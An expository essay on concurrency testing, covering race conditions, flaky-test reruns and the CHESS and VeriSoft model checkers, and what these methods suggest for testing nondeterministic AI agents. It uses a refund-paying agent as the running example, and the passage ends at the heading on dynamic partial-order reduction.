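# Concurrency testing methods and the testing of nondeterministic AI agents

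## Why threads and AI agents behave differently from run to run

Concurrency testing is the testing of programs whose parts run at the same time. These programs are nondeterministic, meaning that the same code, given the same input, can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. This can happen when the parts execute in a different order. AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next, are also nondeterministic. An agent may handle a request correctly a thousand times and then mishandle the same request. Testers of concurrent programs have worked on rare failures like this for decades, and some of what they know may help people who test agents. How much it helps depends on how similar the two kinds of failure are.

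### Two threads and one counter

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program carries out alongside other such sequences. The threads of one program share its memory, so each can read and overwrite what the others have stored. A computer usually has more threads than processors, so the operating system's scheduler lets one thread run for a while, pauses it and lets another continue. MIT's *Reading 20* (2020), a software construction course text, explains that these pauses come at unpredictable moments. The schedule, or interleaving, is the order in which the steps of all the threads execute in one run. A choice point is a step at which more than one thread could go next.

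In the usual example, two threads, A and B, each add one to a shared counter that starts at 0. The addition looks like a single action in source code, but the processor reads the value from memory into a register private to the thread, adds one there, and writes the result back. The other thread can't access that register, so only the order of the reads and writes affects the outcome. Each thread must read before it writes, which leaves six possible orders, or schedules.

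| Schedule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 0 | A writes 1 | B reads 1 | B writes 2 | 2 |
| 2 | B reads 0 | B writes 1 | A reads 1 | A writes 2 | 2 |
| 3 | A reads 0 | B reads 0 | A writes 1 | B writes 1 | 1 |
| 4 | A reads 0 | B reads 0 | B writes 1 | A writes 1 | 1 |
| 5 | B reads 0 | A reads 0 | A writes 1 | B writes 1 | 1 |
| 6 | B reads 0 | A reads 0 | B writes 1 | A writes 1 | 1 |

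Only schedules 1 and 2 give the right answer. In the other four, both threads read 0 before either has written, so both write 1 and one update disappears. This is a race condition, in which the correctness of the result depends on the relative timing of the threads.

The six schedules are not equally likely, so four bad ones do not mean that the program fails two-thirds of the time. If a coin toss settled every choice of which thread runs next, schedules 1 and 2 would each have a probability of 1/4, because they contain only two real choices before one thread finishes and the other must run. The four bad schedules contain three choices and would each have a probability of 1/8, so the program would fail half the time. A real scheduler tends to let a thread run many instructions before interrupting it, so it is unlikely to interrupt between a read and the matching write, which is what causes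 the failure.

In an example program from the textbook chapter *Concurrency* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021), two threads each add one to a shared counter ten million times. The first run printed the correct total, 20,000,000. The next two printed 19,345,221 and 19,221,041, losing between 3 and 4 per cent of the additions. A tester who had stopped after the first run would have passed the program. Larger programs also have many more than six possible schedules, and two threads of ten steps each allow 184,756.

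### The agent's loop

An AI agent consists of a language model, a set of tools, and a program (the harness or scaffold) that connects them. A tool is a function that the model can call, for example to search a database, edit a file or send money. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the loop down formally. At step k the model receives a context C<sub>k</sub>, which holds all the messages so far, and generates a response G<sub>k</sub>, which may include a tool call. The environment then returns a result R<sub>k</sub>, the harness adds it to the context, and the loop starts again. After K steps the run has produced the trajectory

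τ = C<sub>1</sub> ⊕ G<sub>1</sub> ⊕ R<sub>1</sub> ⊕ G<sub>2</sub> ⊕ R<sub>2</sub> ⊕ … ⊕ G<sub>K</sub> ⊕ R<sub>K</sub>,

where ⊕ means that one piece of text follows another. A trajectory is thus the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one run. Vocabulary varies: the AI company Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), speaks of a "trial" where others speak of a run, and uses "transcript" and "trace" as further names for the trajectory.

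Trajectories differ because a model generates text by sampling tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens; at temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most probable one. Each chosen token joins the context used to compute the next probabilities, so one different draw changes the probabilities for everything after it.

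Bjarnason and colleagues measured how soon runs of the same task diverge. They collected 60,000 trajectories of agents repairing faults in software projects, with ten runs of every task under each configuration. For one of the agents at its usual temperature, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by about the fifth token. In the case they describe in most detail, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. In the first run, the agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it planned to check the source code more generally, searched the whole directory and solved the task. Both runs used temperature 0, which in theory should have made them identical, but small numerical differences on the servers that run a model can be enough to make runs diverge.

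An agent has choice points, as a multithreaded program does, but at two levels. Each token is a choice point, and so is each larger action, such as which tool to call. A run of five thousand tokens may contain only ten tool calls, and for many purposes the tool calls matter more. Differences between runs are not always harmful. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, point out that two runs can produce quite different code that satisfies the same requirement, much as schedules 1 and 2 reach the same total in different ways.

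### An agent that pays refunds

A shop's support agent might have one tool that looks up an order, one that returns the shop's refund policy, and one that pays the customer. The agent should use them in that order and pay only if the policy allows it. It does so on nearly every run, but occasionally it pays right after looking up the order, without checking the policy.

This goes wrong at the choice point after the lookup. Suppose the model gives the policy check a probability of 99.9 per cent and the payment 0.1 per cent. Over ten thousand requests, the shop should expect about ten payments without a check. A developer who tries the agent a hundred times before release has roughly a nine in ten chance of seeing none.

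Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a similar simulated support desk, with seven tools and a longer written procedure. Its refund tool pays whether or not the agent has confirmed that the customer is eligible, as Mohammadi says a real payment system would. If the agent skips the check and the customer was entitled to a full refund anyway, both the amount and the message to the customer are correct. Paying without checking should still count as a failure, but it is visible only in the trajectory. Mohammadi asked a language model to judge runs from the request and the final reply alone. On faults that left the reply unchanged, it flagged the faulty runs no more often than their clean counterparts. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. Mohammadi planted the faults by editing scripted runs, so these figures measure how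 well the judges detect faults, not how often an agent skips the check by itself.

### Three sources of variation

*Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2008), which introduced the testing tool CHESS, divides the nondeterminism of a concurrent program into two classes. Interleaving nondeterminism covers the order of the threads and the timing of events such as timers and interruptions. Input nondeterminism covers values that the environment supplies, such as the current time or the contents of a file. For agents, it helps to treat the model's sampling as a third source, because it affects nearly everything an agent does next, which no file or clock does in an ordinary program. Strictly, sampling would fall under input nondeterminism, because the harness receives the model's response from outside.

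The refund agent can go wrong through each of the three:

- **Order of concurrent events.** A customer sends the same request twice and two runs start at once. Both look up the order, both find that no refund has gone out, and both pay. This is the lost update again, with money in place of a counter: both runs read before either writes. MIT's course text has a close relative in which two cash machines check an account that holds one dollar, and each then pays out a dollar.
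- **Inputs from the environment.** The policy tool times out, or returns last year's policy, and the agent proceeds on what it has.
- **Sampling.** The tools respond exactly as they did on a hundred good runs, and the draw falls on the payment.

A single agent that takes one step at a time has little to reorder, so the first source matters mostly where several runs or agents share data. Even then, it may not cause problems. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) examined two agent frameworks, LangGraph and Letta, and found that both refresh the shared state when the model generates its response. This removes the interval in which one of the studied anomalies could occur, and the researchers have not yet found that anomaly in a deployed system.

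The causes of an agent's failure are hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare agents' results to flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code. They note that a developer may not know whether a failure comes from a defect, sampling, the environment or some mixture of these. The distinction between a defect and a sampling artefact is less clear than this list suggests. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an unchecked payment, that probability is itself the defect, even though sampling explains why the payment happened on a particular run.

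### Failures that vanish under observation

A Heisenbug is a failure that tends to vanish when programmers look for it. The name comes from the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the popular idea that observing something disturbs it. The opposite, a failure that occurs every time, is called a Bohrbug.

A programmer who suspects a race condition between threads will often add a statement that prints a variable's value. According to the MIT text, printing can be 100 to 1,000 times slower than the surrounding operations, so it changes when each thread reads and writes, and the schedules that cause the failure stop occurring. The fault is still in the code, and a change of timing elsewhere may bring the failure back. Musuvathi and colleagues describe a test of a concurrent programming library at Microsoft that hung one night after many months without failing, although the nightly suite repeated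 each test hundreds to millions of times. When the researchers isolated the test and ran it repeatedly under the ordinary scheduler, it passed every time.

Agent failures, like Heisenbugs, are rare and hard to reproduce, but observation affects them differently. Logging each token after the sampler has drawn it does not change the probabilities. Adding an instruction to the prompt, such as to explain every step before taking it, changes the context and therefore the odds of the failure. A developer who debugs an agent by asking it for more explanation has roughly the same problem as a programmer whose print statement changes the timing of a threaded program.

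### The comparison

Put side by side, the two examples line up as follows.

| Concurrent program | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Thread schedule: the order in which the threads' steps execute | Agent trajectory: the sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results |
| Scheduler: picks the thread that runs next | Sampler: picks the next token from the model's probabilities |
| Failing schedule: both threads read the counter before either writes | Failing trajectory: the agent looks up the order and pays without checking the policy |

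*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026), a position paper without experiments, gives an account close to the middle row. It describes the agent loop as a scheduler that has at most one unit of work active at a time and lets the model choose the next one by a policy nobody can inspect. Wei also lists ways in which the analogy fits poorly. Classical scheduling theory assumes that a step always gives the same output for the same input and can be retried safely, but a retried model call may give a different answer, and a retried payment may go through twice.

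The comparison between threads and agents is imperfect in other ways. A scheduler only chooses which thread runs next, and the program's code determines what that thread does, whereas a sampler helps determine the step itself. The counter has two options at a choice point, while a model's vocabulary has many thousands. An agent's trajectory also contains tool results, which no sampler chose. The question is whether the table still holds despite these differences, because each method for testing threads relies on some part of its left-hand column.

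There are four competing approaches to testing such systems. Stress testers run the program many times, often under heavy load, and rely on chance to produce a failing schedule. According to *REINS* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to schedule threads, this approach struggles because there are so many possible schedules. Advocates of enumeration use a tool that takes over the scheduler's decisions and forces every run along a schedule it has not yet tried. Musuvathi and colleagues also enumerate, but they prioritize schedules that interrupt threads only a few times, because they think a few interruptions in the right places expose many bugs. Advocates of designed randomness have the tool choose schedules at random, under rules that guarantee each run a known minimum chance of hitting a given kind of bug.

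## The case for repetition: stress tests and flaky-test reruns

The simplest way to look for a rare failure is to run the program repeatedly, as stress testers do. This takes only a loop and a check on the result. The program is unchanged, so no added code, such as a print statement, disturbs its timing. Weiss, Amram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* that even light monitoring code can hide a concurrency bug or trigger one.

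Repetition also raises no false alarms, in the sense that any failure it finds really happened. *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns* (Lam, Winter and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason for using developers' existing test runner. By contrast, iDFlakies, a research tool that shuffles test order to provoke failures, can raise alarms about tests that the developers had switched off.

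Running a test in a loop also exercises everything that differs between runs, including thread order, the network, the clock and random numbers, whereas some tools control only the threads and leave the rest to chance.

### What a number of runs can show

Let p be the probability that a run fails, and suppose that no run affects any other. One run passes with probability 1 − p, and n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

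1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

The reverse question is what a tester can conclude after n runs without a failure. Clean runs never prove that p is zero, but they make large values of p implausible. The usual cut-off is the value at which n clean runs would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n.

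| Runs | Chance of at least one failure if p = 0.001 | Upper bound on p if every run passes (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 0.1% |

The bound means that a program with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty, not that p has a 95 per cent chance of lying below it. A thousand clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, and a service with that rate and a million requests a day would fail on 3,000 of them. The same formula applies to the refund agent that skips its policy check once in a thousand requests, so a developer would need about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

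### What makes tests flaky

Much of the evidence about repetition comes from flaky tests, because software teams often rerun the same tests on the same code. For *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues searched the change history of more than 150 open-source projects at the Apache Software Foundation for "intermit" and "flak". They found 486 changes in 51 projects that probably each fixed a different flaky test. They examined 201 of these closely and could identify the cause in 161.

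In 74 of the 161 cases, the test started an operation and did not wait properly for it to finish. One test started a server, paused for two seconds and assumed the server had answered, so it failed whenever the server was slow. Another 32 cases were concurrency faults in the narrower sense, such as race conditions and deadlocks (threads waiting for each other forever). In 19 cases, the result depended on the order in which the tests ran. The remaining causes included network trouble, the system clock and random numbers.

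Of the 32 concurrency cases, 13 involved more than two threads, but Luo and colleagues judged that none of the failures needed more than two to reproduce. This favors stress testing, because a particular ordering of two threads is more likely to occur by chance than a particular ordering of five. However, the sample may make stress testing look more effective than it is, because it contains only failures that somebody noticed, understood and fixed, and failures that need a rarer coincidence are less likely to be among them.

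### How rare the failures are

Lam and colleagues measured how often flaky tests fail by running the test suites of 44 modules from open-source Java projects 4,000 times each. They found 107 flaky tests in 26 of the modules, with failure rates ranging from one in 4,000 runs to half of all runs. The median rate was below 0.5 per cent, so 100 runs would have less than a 40 per cent chance of exposing a test with the median rate.

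Confirming that a failed test is flaky takes far fewer reruns than finding a failure in a test that has so far passed. A single pass on the same code shows that a failed test is flaky, and flaky tests pass most of the time. In the 4,000 runs, 88 per cent of the flaky tests never failed more than five times in a row, so Lam and colleagues recommend at most five reruns, half of Google's default of ten. For the test that failed only once in those runs, the formula gives about 12,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

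In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) studied Qiskit Terra, the core of a widely used library for programming quantum computers, whose tests run on ordinary machines. They ran its test suite 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, which took about 70 years of processor time. They found 62 flaky tests among 27,026 distinct tests, with a median failure rate of 0.0009. Four failed only once in 10,000 runs. The true failure rate of such a test could plausibly be as low as 0.0000177, in which case a tester would need about 169,000 runs to be confident of seeing a failure. Kim and colleagues propose only a few reruns for routine changes, more at night, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness.

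They also cite an earlier set of 811 flaky tests from Java projects, which other researchers found by running each project's suite 10,000 times. Ten runs would have exposed 26 per cent of those tests, a hundred runs 45 per cent and a thousand runs 67 per cent. Each tenfold increase in runs exposed roughly another fifth or more of the set, with no sign of levelling off, so 10,000 runs probably missed some flaky tests too.

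### When runs are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each run's result is independent of the others. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, tested a version of this assumption on the same Java data. For each pair of flaky tests, they calculated the share of runs with at least one failure in which both tests failed. They then grouped tests that tended to fail together. Of 810 flaky tests, 606 (75 per cent) fell into 45 clusters, which averaged 13.5 tests each.

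Two tests from the Ambari project, for example, failed in the same 8 of the 10,000 runs and in no others, each time because a network connection was refused. If they had failed independently, the expected number of runs in which both failed would have been 0.0064. Parry and colleagues traced 25 of the clusters to network trouble and 14 to outside services or libraries. Only 10 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had any clusters, and a single cluster in one project held 113 tests.

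Thirteen failures in one night may therefore be one piece of evidence. These clusters link different tests within one run, while the detection formula concerns successive runs of the same test. But the causes of these failures suggest that successive runs are linked too. A network fault that makes thirteen tests fail may well last several minutes, and a rerun started ten seconds later would run into the same fault.

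Lam and colleagues found a clear case of such a link. Three tests in one project each reserved one of 152 network ports on every run by creating a file, and nothing deleted the files. On a fresh machine, all three tests passed fifty times, ran out of ports during the fifty-first run and failed on every run after that. Because the researchers switched to a new machine after every hundred runs, the tests had a failure rate of about 50 per cent. If the failures were independent, ten runs would almost certainly reveal one at that rate. But these failures would not appear in the first fifty runs on a machine, or even in a million runs if each used a fresh machine.

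Dependence between runs can make a failure much less likely to appear than the formula implies. Suppose that a test fails in 1 per cent of runs on one day in ten, when the network is bad, and never on other days. Its average failure rate is 0.001, so the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs. If all the runs take place on one day, the real chance is about 10 per cent, because the network is good on nine days in ten. A hundred runs on each of ten days would raise it to 48 per cent. Dependence also makes the 3/n bound less reliable, since a thousand clean runs on one good day may provide little more information than a hundred.

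Dependence between runs may also explain why reruns sometimes do badly even at the easier task of getting a flaky test to pass. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites an earlier result that the rerun feature in Maven, a common build tool for Java, confirmed only 23 per cent of flaky failures as flaky. An immediate rerun is likely to share much of the state that made the test fail.

### Load and hardware

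The p in the formula depends on the program, the machine and the load on that machine. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023) compared 27 settings of processor power, memory and other resources across 52 projects, and found that the setting affected the failure rate of 46.5 per cent of the flaky tests. When Kim and colleagues tested Qiskit, the library's developers told them they were running more tests in parallel than the project normally does. The researchers saw less flakiness after they reduced the number.

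For a multithreaded program, load changes when the operating system interrupts each thread. This makes some schedules more likely and others less likely, in ways the tester does not choose. A stress test therefore samples schedules from an unknown distribution. The 3/n bound holds only for that distribution, so it does not carry over to a customer's machine with more processors or a slower disk.

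*Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2024) reports no correlation between load and flaky failures (r = 0.08) in 1.5 million test executions of SAP HANA, a large commercial database system. This does not necessarily contradict the previous point, because the study measured load as the number of tests per hour across about a thousand machines. Software spreads those tests evenly, so a busy hour need not mean that any one machine was short of resources. Slower machines did have more flaky failures (r = 0.74).

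A tool called Shaker applies load by running other programs that compete with the test for processor time and memory. Its developers reported that it exposed 95 per cent of 75 flaky tests from Android applications, against 37.5 per cent for the same number of plain reruns. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, repeated the comparison on 137 Python tests that earlier researchers had found flaky. They ran each test 100 times plainly and 100 times under load, on different hardware from the original. Load exposed 51 of the tests and plain reruns exposed 49, a difference that chance could easily explain. Together the two methods exposed 62 of the 137, or 45.3 per cent.

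Load did help expose failures caused by timing. One test made two web requests and checked that a recording program had logged both. It passed all 100 runs without load but failed 51 times under load, because the recorder fell behind. But most of the flaky tests with a known cause depended on random numbers or the network, which a busy processor hardly affects.

Of the 75 tests that did not reproduce, 61 passed every time. Leal and colleagues infer that a larger budget would recover few of them, but their data are not enough to show this. A test that passes 200 times in a row may still have a failure rate of 1.5 per cent, and the typical flaky test in the study by Lam and colleagues fails less often than that. Leal and colleagues also ran each test alone, whereas the original researchers had run whole suites. When Lam and colleagues ran their 107 flaky tests alone, 4,000 times each, only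 50 of them both passed and failed. Rare failures and running the tests alone may therefore explain the low reproduction rate as much as the new hardware does. All 61 tests had already failed elsewhere, so a tester who declared them sound after a hundred clean runs would have been wrong.

### Rerunning until the test passes

Software teams use repetition to dismiss failures as well as to find them. When a test fails, they run it again on the same code, and if it passes they treat the failure as noise. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber et al., 2021) calls this the most common strategy for flaky tests and warns that it can mask real bugs.

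Repetition also uses a lot of computing time. According to Berndt and colleagues, SAP uses 500 hours of it a day on restarts after flaky failures in the main line of HANA alone. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) studied builds, the automated jobs that compile and test a change, in 1,960 Java projects. Of the 52,610 builds that developers had rerun, 67.73 per cent contained a job that failed in one run and passed in another. More than 10,000 of these needed at least two reruns before the result changed, and a few needed as many as 20. The share would be far lower among all builds, because developers tend to rerun a build when they already suspect that the failure is flaky.

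In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) report that the Chromium browser project reruns a failing test up to five times, and that one pass is enough to stop the test from blocking the build. Suppose a programmer introduces a race condition that makes a test fail half the time. This rule blocks the build only if all six runs fail, and the probability of that is 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6 per cent. Even if the test fails nine times out of ten, the fault gets through almost half the time. The rule reliably stops faults that appear on every run, but it lets through most intermittent faults, which are the ones stress testing is meant to find.

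Such faults are not unusual. In the Apache study, 24 per cent of the repairs changed the program as well as the test, and 94 per cent of those fixed a real bug. So in more than a fifth of the cases, the flaky test was a symptom of a bug in the program.

A team that ignores a test because of its flaky history also risks missing real faults. Haben and colleagues examined 10,000 Chromium builds from 2022, of which 2,415 contained at least one test that failed all its reruns. In 1,766 of those, every such test had been flaky in some other build, so a team that ignored flaky tests would have missed all of these failures. Haben and colleagues counted a failure as a fault only if the test failed all five reruns, so these figures leave out faults that a passing rerun concealed.

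### What defenders reply

A defender of repetition can answer that this is an objection to discarding results, and that a team can rerun tests without discarding five failures because of one pass. Berndt and colleagues measure flakiness as a rate, the number of flaky failures divided by the number of executions, and note that most of HANA's larger tests are flaky if they run often enough. A team that tracks this rate can notice when a change raises it from 0.1 to 5 per cent, even though every build eventually passes. This seems right, but the team needs enough runs before and after each change to tell the two rates apart, so reruns lose some of the low overhead that made them attractive.

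SAP has also tried avoiding many reruns by comparing new error messages with those from past flaky failures, as *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching* (2023) describes. At least 96 per cent of the failures that matched were flaky, and the method used about 62 per cent less machine time than reruns. However, it would still classify a new fault as flaky if the fault produced a familiar message.

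Testers can address the problem of load by varying the conditions on purpose. Lam and colleagues advise running a suite in many different orders a few times each, instead of in one order many times. The failure rate differed significantly between orders for 70 of the 98 tests they could compare. Limiting tests' processor time or memory is another easy variation, although the Python results suggest that it mainly helps find timing faults.

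Weiss and colleagues vary inputs and timing settings systematically. They run a program under many combinations, fit a statistical model that predicts how often each one fails, and steer later runs towards those that seem most likely to fail. On 17 small concurrency bugs, this often raised the failure rate about tenfold compared with choosing combinations at random. The method needs no access to the program's code. However, they tested it in a simulator, where short Python functions stood in for threads and the settings included the delays between their steps. Few real programs let a tester adjust the delay between a read and the matching write. The experiment supports steering where the tester has some influence over timing, which is already a step towards controlling the schedule.

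Repeated runs, even varied ones, leave no record of which schedules they covered. A thousand clean runs may have followed the same few schedules. When a run does fail, repeating the loop may not reproduce the failure. This happened with the Microsoft library test, whose failure the CHESS researchers reproduced only by taking control of the scheduler.

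## The case for enumeration: stateless model checking

A controlled scheduler is a testing tool that replaces the operating system in choosing which thread runs next at each choice point. It records every choice, so a programmer can repeat a failing schedule exactly. It can also make each run follow a new schedule. If the program has a finite number of schedules, the tool eventually tries them all, and if none fails, no order of the threads can make the program fail on the input tested.

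This technique is called stateless model checking. Model checking automatically explores every state a system can reach, where a state includes the contents of memory and the position of every thread. Earlier model checkers worked on simplified descriptions of a system and stored each state they visited to avoid exploring it twice. *Model Checking for Programming Languages using VeriSoft* (Godefroid, 1997) extended model checking to ordinary C programs, whose states are too large to store and compare efficiently. VeriSoft, developed at Bell Laboratories, stores only the choices made in the current run, not the states. It returns to an earlier point by restarting the program and repeating the choices that led there.

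One early subject for VeriSoft was a 2,500-line program that controls robots picking up objects from a table. The robots occasionally stopped moving, and the fault was extremely hard to reproduce. Within a few minutes, VeriSoft found a 29-step sequence that led to it. One process was stuck in a loop, and the others were waiting for it.

Eleven years later, Musuvathi and colleagues applied the same approach to large multithreaded programs at Microsoft. Their tool, CHESS, intercepts a program's calls to the library functions that create threads, take locks or wait. It requires no changes to the program's source code or the operating system. CHESS lets only one thread run at a time and can switch to another at any of these calls.

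### The search, step by step

The basic search is a loop:

1. Run the program to the end. At each choice point, record which threads could have run and which one did.
2. Go back through the record to the last choice point that has an untried option.
3. Restart the program from the same initial state and repeat every choice up to that point.
4. Take an untried option there. Let a default rule make the remaining choices, and record them as before.
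5. Stop when no choice point has an untried option left.

By default, CHESS lets the current thread run until it finishes, has to wait, or voluntarily yields. The search below uses this rule on the shared counter from the first section, with thread A going first and schedules numbered as in the earlier table.

| Run | Repeated prefix | New choice | Resulting schedule | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
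| 1 | none | A | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | A reads | B | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | A reads, B reads | A | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | none | B | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | B reads | A | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | B reads, A reads | B | 6 | 1 |

The second run loses an update every time anyone repeats the search, because the search has no randomness. The complete search takes six runs, each with a different schedule.

### What the search needs

Step 3 works only if the same choices always lead to the same state. Each thread must therefore be deterministic, doing the same thing whenever it reads the same values. Real programs break this rule in small ways. For example, many set up a data structure the first time a thread uses it, so the first run contains steps that later runs lack. CHESS avoids this problem with a few warm-up runs, but it then cannot test how the set-up steps interleave with other threads. If a replay still goes wrong, CHESS tries the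 same prefix once more. If that fails too, it continues from whatever state the program has reached. The search can then continue, but it misses some schedules, and finding no bugs does not rule out bugs in those schedules.

The number of options at each choice point must also be finite. It always is when the options are threads. For other choices, VeriSoft provides an operation, VS_toss, which a tester can use to simulate the unpredictable behaviour of an outside system. VS_toss(n) has n + 1 possible results, and the search tries them all.

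Every run must start from the same known state. CHESS leaves this to the tester, on the grounds that most test frameworks already clean up memory, disk and network between runs. A test that leaves files behind would violate this condition, like the test in the previous section that used up its network ports.

Finally, every run must end. In *Awaiting for Godot*, Jonsson, Lång and Sagonas (2022) describe a common problem in which a thread waits in a loop for another thread to set a variable. The loop can repeat any number of times, and each number gives a different schedule, so the search never finishes. Testers can cap the number of repetitions, but a low cap may hide a failure and a high one may make the search too long. Jonsson and colleagues replace loops whose repetitions change nothing with a single step that cannot run until the loop's exit condition holds. CHESS instead lowers the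 priority of threads that yield while waiting, so that the thread they are waiting for can run.

### What a finished search proves

Godefroid proved that, under these conditions, the search finds every deadlock. If any schedule violates an assertion (a check the programmer writes into the code, such as that the counter equals 2), the search also finds a violation of that assertion. If the search finishes and every run was clean, the program cannot fail on that input under any schedule, whereas clean stress runs only make a high failure rate implausible.

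The proof covers only the choices that the tool controls. CHESS normally switches threads only at calls to synchronization functions, such as taking a lock. The faulty counter's bug is that it has no such calls. If CHESS did nothing more, it would run each addition as a block, get a final value of 2 in every run, and report no failure. Musuvathi and colleagues reduce this problem by running a race detector during the first few runs. The detector looks for threads that use the same memory without synchronization, and CHESS adds choice points where it finds them. CHESS can still miss races that do not show up in those first runs.

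Other inputs need separate searches. Many of these algorithms also assume sequential consistency, meaning all threads observe reads and writes in one common order. Some processors give weaker guarantees, and researchers have adapted the algorithms to several weaker memory models.

In *Software Model Checking*, Godefroid (2003) is cautious about calling systematic search "verification". He sees it as useful in practice mainly for finding errors that are otherwise hard to detect and reproduce. A tester can check only some configurations against some properties, so the method is closer to testing than to proof.

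### A deadlock seen once in months

One such error made the Microsoft library test hang one night after many months of passing. The researchers changed the test to run once instead of several hundred times and started CHESS. In just over twenty seconds, CHESS reported a deadlock on its 6,737th schedule. A second search found the same deadlock after the same number of schedules. When the researchers used CHESS to replay the recorded schedule, the deadlock appeared immediately.

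They then replayed the schedule in a debugger. Stepping through a multithreaded program is normally unpredictable, but here only one thread ran at a time and the order was fixed. The fault involved two worker threads and a queue of tasks. Worker A registered to process the tasks, but the scheduler interrupted it before it received them. Worker B then began to cancel the tasks and was interrupted after the first. The code had not marked the cancellation as in progress, so when A resumed, it processed tasks that B was cancelling. This caused an error that left the program deadlocked. One researcher went from setting up CHESS to reproducing the deadlock in less than an hour.

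CHESS found 27 bugs in eight Microsoft systems, of which 25 were previously unknown. Twenty-one of those 25 had never appeared in many months of stress runs, and the other four had caused occasional unexplained failures. CHESS also reproduced every stress-test failure reported to the researchers. One bug, in a library for parallel queries, had caused more than 30 test failures that had seemed unrelated.

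These results are strong evidence that stress testing misses bugs that a controlled scheduler can find. They do not show how many bugs CHESS missed, because nobody knew the total. They are also weaker evidence for exhaustive enumeration than for control and replay. CHESS tried schedules with few interruptions first and reproduced the four unexplained failures with at most two interruptions each, so the search was useful even without finishing.

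### Exponential growth

The main objection to enumeration is that most searches cannot finish. With n threads and k total steps, the number of schedules can grow roughly as n<sup>k</sup>. Musuvathi and colleagues say a realistic test often performs thousands of synchronization operations per run.

In the deadlock search, CHESS tried roughly 330 schedules a second. At that rate, trying all 184,756 schedules of two threads with ten steps each would take about nine minutes. Two threads with twenty steps each have about 138 billion schedules, which would take about 13 years. A thousandfold increase in speed would allow only about five more steps per thread in the same time.

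Storing no states makes the problem worse. Godefroid measured this on the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if they all pick up the fork on their left, they wait forever. With four philosophers, there are only 708 distinct transitions (moves from one state to another). A plain stateless search executed 386,816 transitions, repeating each one about 546 times on average.

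### Schedules that differ only on paper

Much of this enumeration is unnecessary. If one thread writes to x and another writes to y, the order of the two writes makes no difference, so a search needs to try only one. Partial-order reduction skips the redundant orders.

The method depends on a definition of independence. Two steps t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub> are independent if two conditions hold in every state of the program:

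- Neither step can make the other possible or impossible.
- If both steps are possible, then t<sub>1</sub> followed by t<sub>2</sub> leads to the same state as t<sub>2</sub> followed by t<sub>1</sub>.

In practice, steps of different threads are independent if they use different shared variables, or if both only read. A read and a write of the same variable are dependent, as are two writes to it and two attempts to take the same lock.

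The happens-before relation records the part of a schedule's order that matters. Within a run, step e happens before a later step e′ if both belong to the same thread or if they are dependent. If e happens before e′ and e′ happens before e″, then e also happens before e″. Two runs are equivalent if they contain the same steps with the same happens-before relation. You can then turn one into the other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring independent steps. Researchers call each group of equivalent runs a Mazurkiewicz trace.

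In the counter example, the two reads are the only steps of different threads that are independent. Schedules 3 and 5 differ only in the order of those reads, and so do schedules 4 and 6. The six schedules therefore fall into four classes.

| Class | Schedules | Order that matters | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A writes before B reads | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | B writes before A reads | 2 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | Both read first, then A writes before B | 1 |
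| 4 | 4 and 6 | Both read first, then B writes before A | 1 |

The first four runs of the search above already cover one schedule from each class. Godefroid's algorithm avoids the last two by using a sleep set, a list of steps that the search temporarily may not take. After the first three runs, the search has tried everything that begins with A's read, so it puts that step in the sleep set until a dependent step runs. In run 4, B reads and then writes. The write is dependent on A's read and removes it from the set, so A can then read. Runs 5 and 6 would both have A read directly after B's read, while A's read is still in the sleep set, so the search skips them.

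### Dynamic partial-order reduction

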